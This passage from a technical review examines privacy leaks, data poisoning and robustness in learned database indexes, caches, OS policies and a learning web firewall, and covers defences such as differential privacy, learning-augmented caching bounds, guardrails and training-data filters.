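Suppose an attacker thinks A is as likely to have run a certain query as not, so the odds are 1 to 1. Seeing the model can multiply the odds by at most e^ε. With ε = 1 this factor is about 2.72, so the attacker's estimate of the probability that A ran the query can rise to at most 2.72/3.72, or 73%.

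If the attacker instead wants to know whether A ran a group of five related queries, the limit applies once for each query, and the factor becomes e^5, or about 148:

| Related queries | Largest increase in the odds | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% | 60% |

These are upper limits, and a real attacker may learn much less. But a dashboard that sends the same query every few minutes would soon exceed any useful limit on single queries. To protect all of a user's queries together, the system has to limit each user's total contribution to the training data or add much more noise.

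Retraining weakens the guarantee too. Under the simplest accounting rule, the ε values of successive retrainings add up. A record in Bao's memory can go through 20 retrainings, so at ε = 1 each the total would be 20, which would allow the odds to rise by a factor of nearly 500 million. To keep the total at 1, each retraining would need ε = 0.05 and roughly 20 times as much noise. More careful accounting gives lower totals, but an operator who fixes a total privacy budget must still stop using old records once the budget runs out.

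Indexes are especially hard to protect, because one new record changes the position of every larger key. Suppose a column has 1,024 possible values and its index stores, for each value, the number of records up to and including it. One record can change all 1,024 totals. To hide that record at ε = 1, independent noise added to each total must have a standard deviation of about 1,450 records.

A range tree reduces the noise by counting the records in blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 values. Each record falls into only 11 blocks, so each block needs much less noise. Any total is the sum of at most ten blocks, and its noise has a standard deviation of at most about 50. Du and colleagues add noise with a range tree, then fit straight segments to the noisy totals. They prove that the number of irrelevant records a lookup fetches grows only slowly with the number of possible values. They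 also show that adding noise while training the model, the more obvious method, does no better than existing private indexes that use no model.

Their design protects data from a cloud operator who watches an encrypted database, and it treats the list of key values as public. It hides how many records share a value, but not whether a value is present. In the seven-key table each key has one record, so whether A has stored 33 is a question of presence, which the design does not hide.

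Private training also fails to protect response times if the system consults the original data again. Even if a learned index trained its line privately, a lookup would start at the predicted slot and then search the real array for B's record. The length of that search depends on the record's true position, and therefore on A's exact keys. Du and colleagues' approach avoids this by fetching everything in a noisy range and discarding the irrelevant records inside the enclave.

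*Differential Privacy Under Fire* (Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan) describes attacks on PINQ and Airavat, two systems that protect privacy by adding noise to the answers of users' queries. An attacker could write a query that runs slowly only if it meets a certain person's record. The delay then reveals that the record is present, even though the noise hides this in the answer. *Side-channel attacks on query-based data anonymization* uses timing and error messages to reconstruct database records with 100% accuracy while keeping the total ε below 1. Its attacks exploit ordinary query optimisation, in which the database skips part of a query when the data make it unnecessary.

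Measurements of how private training affects the performance of learned databases, caches and indexes are also hard to find. Du and colleagues support their design with a formal analysis, and the decoys in Tirmazi's private Bloom filters allow a rough estimate of extra disk reads. Neither shows how much slower a busy shared database would become. Wutschitz and colleagues could not measure the effect on language models either, because the service they used to train GPT-3 did not offer private training.

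### How to label a private model

Information-flow tracking labels each piece of data and passes the label on to anything computed from it. Wutschitz and colleagues use labels that list the users who may read an item. A result that depends on several items may go only to users on every item's list. If only A may read A's queries and only B may read B's, a model trained on both has an empty list, so nobody may use it.

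Strictly applied, the same label also covers every response time that depends on the model, so B could not even learn when B's own query had finished. The shared model is usable only if someone declassifies it, which means deliberately allowing more people to see it.

Wutschitz and colleagues treat differentially private training as a form of declassification. Once the operator has chosen an acceptable ε, the trained model can become public. How small ε must be is an open question. They note that, in theory, only values up to 1 might give meaningful protection, but that values up to 10 have stopped known attacks in practice. At ε = 10, the guarantee allows an attacker's confidence that particular data was used in training to rise from 50% to 99.995%. An operator who makes such a model public relies much more on the failure of known attacks than on the mathematical limit.

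A simple "public" label also does not record how privacy loss accumulates. Two public models trained on the same records at ε = 1 can together reveal as much as one model trained at ε = 2. A label could record how much of each user's privacy budget a model has used, but the system would then need rules for adding up those amounts as well as for combining lists of readers. It is also unclear who should choose ε, since the operator benefits from a more accurate model while the users whose data trained it bear the risk.

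The same tracking can also label data from untrusted users and keep it out of models that serve other people. If nothing A does can affect B's model, A can neither leak data to B through it nor poison it. Separate models therefore address both harms, while constant-time responses hide A's data from B but do not stop A from poisoning the model they share.

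## Limiting the damage when the model is wrong

If user A can still influence the model that serves user B, the operator has to limit how much harm a bad prediction can do. The usual protections for online services help less here than with ordinary software.

### Validation and rate limits

Input validation rejects requests that break a rule, such as an order dated in a thirteenth month, but most attacks on learned components consist of valid requests. A few hundred orders with the same date can crash the learned index ALEX, even though a shop might receive any one of them. The harm comes from the combination of requests and from what the index already holds, so checking requests one at a time does not prevent it.

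A rate limit caps how many requests each user may send. Schuster and colleagues consider a version for ALEX that would block any user whose insertions cause many node splits. An index usually has no record of who is inserting a key, because the database checks accounts in a separate layer, so engineers would have to pass users' identities down to the index. Each operator would also have to tune the threshold to its own workload. Even then, an attacker could evade the limit by slowing down, mixing the insertions with ordinary requests, or using several accounts.

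On a machine with 16 GB of memory, the team's attack with runs of neighbouring keys needed 14 million insertions, which took 14 seconds. A limit of 1,000 insertions a second per account would lengthen this to almost four hours, which might give an administrator time to react, but an attacker with ten accounts could finish in 23 minutes. The limit would not stop the duplicate-key attack, which needs so few insertions that it would take less than 12 hours even at one a minute.

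An operator could instead limit the index's total memory, which does not require identifying users. The server would stay up, but once the attacker had used up that memory, honest users could not add records either.

### Why a patch is not enough

After an ordinary attack, engineers can often fix the faulty code and restart the system, but a model keeps what it learned before the fix. Suppose the shop installs a patch to stop queries like the six slow ones that made its database switch plans. The running times of those six are still among the component's last 100 records, so it keeps choosing the slower plan until they drop out. ALEX has a similar problem because it never retrains its internal nodes. A corrected splitting rule would prevent further growth, but the oversized pointer arrays would remain until somebody rebuilt the index.

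The operator can retrain the model on clean data or roll it back to an earlier copy. Retraining requires knowing which records came from the attacker, and rolling back requires a copy from before the attack. Suppose the operator saves the model every seven days, poisoning begins on day 10, and somebody notices on day 30. The copies from days 14, 21 and 28 may be poisoned, so the operator has to return to day 7 and loses 23 days of learning. If the poisoned records are still in the training log, the next retraining will poison the model again.

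Cleaning a learned index's training data is even harder, because the data are the users' own records. If the operator drops suspicious keys, it may delete genuine data.

### Algorithms with predictions

Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and to design the surrounding algorithm to limit the harm from the model's errors. Research on algorithms with predictions evaluates such designs by their consistency, which is their performance when predictions are perfect, and their robustness, which is their worst performance when predictions are arbitrarily bad. Both are usually expressed as the ratio of the algorithm's cost to the lowest cost possible with full knowledge of the future. *Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions* (2020) credits Purohit and colleagues with first defining the two terms in this context, and warns that definitions vary slightly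 between papers, which makes results hard to compare.

*Competitive caching with machine learned advice* (Lykouris and Vassilvitskii, 2018) introduces the idea of limiting this damage with a search of a sorted array. Like ALEX's exponential search, it starts at the predicted slot and takes about 2 × log2(error) steps. In a table of a million keys, the search takes about 6 steps if the prediction is off by 8 slots, compared with 20 for an ordinary binary search. No error can exceed a million slots, so even with the worst model the search takes only about 40 steps, twice as many as binary search. By this estimate, the model saves steps only if its error is below about 1,000 slots.

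A full cache must discard a page whenever it loads another. The best page to discard is the one whose next request is furthest in the future. A model can predict when users will next request each page, but a cache that follows these predictions blindly can perform very badly when they are wrong.

Suppose a cache holds two pages, and users request page C once and then alternate between A and B. The model predicts A and B correctly but wrongly predicts that C will be requested again immediately, so the cache never discards C. Instead, it discards A to load B, then B to load A. The first 1,000 requests all miss, although the best policy would have missed only three times, and the single wrong prediction causes almost all of these misses. On a shared machine, C could belong to an attacker who had trained the model to make that prediction.

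Lykouris and Vassilvitskii's algorithm, Predictive Marker, is based on an older method called Marker. Marker marks each page when a user requests it and discards only unmarked pages. If every page is marked when it needs space, it clears the marks and starts again. Predictive Marker uses the model only to help choose among the unmarked pages. In the example, C soon becomes the only unmarked page, so the cache discards it after four misses in total. The number of misses is at most

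2 + O(min(√(η/OPT), log k))

times the lowest possible number, OPT. Here η is the total error of the predicted times, and O(...) hides a constant factor. With perfect predictions the ratio is at most 2. It rises as the predictions get worse, but never beyond a multiple of log k.

*Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) improves on this with a method called GUARD, which follows the model until there is evidence of a mistake. GUARD works in phases, each lasting until every page that was in the cache at the start has been requested or discarded. If a user requests a page that the cache discarded earlier in the same phase, the model has probably made a mistake. GUARD then discards a random page that has not been used since the phase began, and keeps the requested page in the cache until the next phase.

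In the example, the warning is the request for A just after the cache discarded it. C is the only page that has gone unused, so GUARD discards it, again after four misses. Perfect predictions never trigger the protection, so with them GUARD has the fewest misses possible.

The limits below are multiples of the lowest possible number of misses. H_k is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k, or about 5.19 for a cache of 100 pages.

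| Method | Limit with perfect predictions | Limit with any predictions | The same for 100 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the model blindly | 1 | None | None |
| Switching between the model and least-recently-used | 2 | 2k | 200 |
| Predictive Marker | 2 | 4H_k | 20.7 |
| GUARD | 1 | 2H_k + 2 | 12.4 |
| Marker, without a model | Not applicable | 2H_k − 1 | 9.4 |

GUARD's worst-case bound with a bad model is slightly worse than Marker's with no model. An attacker who controls the predictions might therefore still make the cache perform somewhat worse than its non-learned counterpart, but GUARD limits the damage. GUARD adds a small, fixed amount of work to each request, whereas an earlier method that is also optimal with perfect predictions has to recompute the best solution for the whole history at every cache miss.

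### Running two methods side by side

The idea behind the switching method in the table also works for many other components. An index, for example, could alternate between one step of a learned search and one step of a binary search, and stop when either finds the key. The lookup would never take more than twice as many steps as the better method would alone. If the learned search needs 6 steps and the binary search 20, the lookup finishes at the 11th step. If a bad model raises the learned search to 5,000 steps, the lookup finishes at the 40th.

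A database could run a learned plan and a conventional plan for the same read-only query, giving each plan half of the processor's time. If one plan needs 2 seconds of processor time and the other needs 60, the faster plan returns the answer after about 4 seconds.

A cache cannot hold two full sets of pages, so the combined version counts the misses each policy would have had and imitates the one with fewer. A least-recently-used cache can have up to k times the lowest possible number of misses, and doubling this gives the combined version's limit of 2k. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison detects errors slowly. If the conventional policy is also doing badly, the model can make many mistakes before it falls behind.

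### What the bounds leave out

The caching bounds count only misses, not the time needed to run the model or the memory needed to store it or to simulate a second policy. Running two query plans together may also take twice the memory. Attackers can target a resource that a bound doesn't cover, as they did with ALEX, which limits lookup time, by exhausting its memory.

The bounds also limit only the total misses across all users. Suppose the best policy would have 1,000 misses in 100,000 requests. A bound of twice as many allows 1,000 more, and all of them could fall on one user who makes only 1,100 requests and would otherwise have had 20 misses. That user's miss rate would rise from about 2% to 93% without breaking the guarantee.

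The ratio compares the cache's misses with those of the best policy for the same requests, including the attacker's. An attacker who requests thousands of useless pages makes even the best policy miss more often, so the ratio can stay low while honest users wait much longer. The same attack would also slow down users of a cache that had no model.

The bounds do not cover leakage either, as the timing attack on the PGM-index showed. Switching between policies can add a leak, because the choice of policy depends on every user's past requests. Limiting leakage takes other methods, such as differential privacy.

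### Guardrails for learned system policies

Proving a bound requires stating the problem precisely in mathematical terms, and many decisions in an operating system are too complicated for that. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes guardrails that monitor learned policies while they run. Each guardrail has a property that should hold, a trigger for checking it, and an action to take if the check fails.

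A property can concern the model's inputs, such as whether they resemble its training data; its outputs, such as whether they would allocate more memory than the machine has; or the results, such as whether any task that is ready to run waits more than 100 milliseconds. The trigger is either a timer or a call to a particular kernel function. The action can record the problem, replace the model with a conventional policy, retrain the model, or slow down or stop some tasks.

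The team tested a guardrail on LinnOS, which sends a read to another drive with the same data when it predicts that the first drive will be slow. Once a second, the guardrail checks whether more than 5% of reads have been mistakenly sent to a slow drive, and if so, it switches the model off. After that, average read times fell below those of LinnOS without the guardrail. The paper shows this in a graph of one case. It does not report how much time the checks take, so the overhead of such monitors is still unknown.

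Attackers can also stay below the threshold. On a drive that serves 10,000 reads a second, 500 could go wrong every second without triggering the guardrail, and all 500 could belong to one tenant. Detecting this would require separate statistics for each tenant, but many components lack the tenant identities needed to collect them.

*LDOS*, a SIGOPS article about a project to build an operating system around learned policies, notes that a wrong decision deep in the kernel is hard to detect, whereas people can often recognise a chatbot's wrong answer. The project combines run-time monitors with training methods that use formal verification to check a policy's behaviour. Saxena, Chen and colleagues caution that such verification relies on a simplified description of the system, so the real system may behave differently.

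Designers can also let the model control less. Orca, which controls how fast a computer sends data over a network, leaves moment-to-moment decisions to a conventional algorithm and uses its model only for less frequent adjustments. This works well for network traffic but is harder to apply to other components.

### Setting off the fallback on purpose

An attacker may want the guardrail to switch the model off. In the LinnOS example, an attacker could disable the model for every user by pushing the error rate above 5% at a single check, perhaps with sudden bursts of traffic that the model cannot predict. The published rule does not switch the model back on. If the system switched it back on after a minute, the attacker would have to repeat the burst about once a minute to keep the model off.

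Triggering the fallback normally removes only the model's benefit, because users still get the service that the conventional policy provides. The loss can be much larger if the operator has come to rely on the model. Suppose a company needs ten servers with the conventional policy and six with the learned one, and has kept only six. Triggering the fallback would leave it with 60% of the capacity it needs. Learned Bloom filters that fall back to ordinary ones have the same problem with memory.

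Other guardrail actions can be riskier. The team warns that malicious processes could force frequent retraining. If a guardrail retrains the model because its inputs look unfamiliar, the attacker's inputs may end up in the new training data. A guardrail that stops a low-priority task to free up memory could stop an innocent tenant's work. Several guardrails may also interfere with one another, so that correcting one problem causes another and the system oscillates between them.

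### Filtering the training data

Operators can also try to keep poisoned data away from the model. *WAPP* (2026) tests this for a firewall that learns from live web traffic. WAPP learns what honest input looks like in each field of a website and blocks everything else, whereas most web firewalls block known attack patterns. If all the usernames it has seen contain only letters and digits, it blocks one with a quotation mark, which attackers often use to insert database commands.

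An attacker can widen such a rule by sending values with unusual characters while the system is learning. The tests assumed that these requests had already passed the existing firewall. On the username field of a practice website, the learner without a filter had 990 honest requests to train on:

| Poisoned share of training data | Approximate number of poisoned requests | Attacks admitted afterwards |
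|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 100% |

The paper classes the learner as "degraded" at 0.2% and "broken" at 0.5%. The poisoned rules still accepted all the honest usernames in the test, so an operator who relied on user complaints would have noticed nothing. A free-text comment field admitted 30% of attacks even without poisoning, because honest comments contain much of the same punctuation.

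The trust filter uses up to seven signals. It checks whether the existing firewall flagged a request, whether the request succeeded, and whether similar requests came from at least 50 addresses over at least 12 hours. It can also require a minimum number of requests and cap how many come from one address. A rule may admit a special character only if at least 90% of the values seen in the field contain it.

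On a separate set of 1,080 honest and 116 poisoned requests, the filter reduced the share of attacks admitted from 35% to 9%. The share of rules that admitted at least one attack fell from 73% to 11%. A score that combines the two measures rose from 53% to 90%, compared with 62% for an older method of profiling web requests.

The filter left 40 of the 116 poisoned requests in the training data. The 90% threshold helped most. It restricts what the system can learn from requests without removing any. The cap on requests per address made no difference in these tests.

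An attacker must send nine requests for every honest one to push a character over the 90% threshold if honest users never type it. The paper's adaptive attacker used 60 addresses for more than 12 hours, which satisfied the checks on addresses and time. But the attacker's character never appeared in more than half of the values, and the resulting rules admitted no attacks.

### What filtering costs honest users

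The same threshold also excludes characters that honest people use. The full defence stopped every attack on the username and comment fields at poisoning levels up to 10%, but the firewall also blocked 12 of 15 honest usernames and every honest comment in the test.

In another test, lowering the threshold to 10% cut the number of honest usernames blocked from 28 of 43 to none, and the rule still stopped all 13 real attacks. But an attacker can meet a 10% threshold with only one request for every nine honest ones, and the adaptive attacker's character would easily have passed. The poisoning tests used thresholds between 70% and 95%, so they do not show that a rule lenient enough for honest users can also resist poisoning.

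An attacker could also try to make the rule stricter. Every honest comment in the sample contained a space. If 1,000 such comments arrived and an attacker added 112 without spaces, only 89.9% would contain one. Calculating from the published threshold, the rule would then exclude spaces and block almost every real comment. The adaptive attacker in *WAPP* tried only to add characters to those the rule allows.

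Before enforcing a rule, WAPP replays honest and hostile requests to see which ones the rule blocks. This check is necessary because WAPP's confidence score mostly reflects how much data the system has. The rule that blocked 28 of 43 honest usernames scored 0.77 out of 1, above the suggested cut-off of 0.59. As with QO-Advisor's trial runs, the check can miss errors that its test cases don't cover. An earlier test with a narrower range of characters had found no false alarms for rules with that score.

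A database could use some of these signals if it recorded which account sent each query. The results would probably be worse than WAPP's, because PACE's poison queries run successfully and look much like normal ones, while attacks on websites tend to contain unusual characters or to fail.
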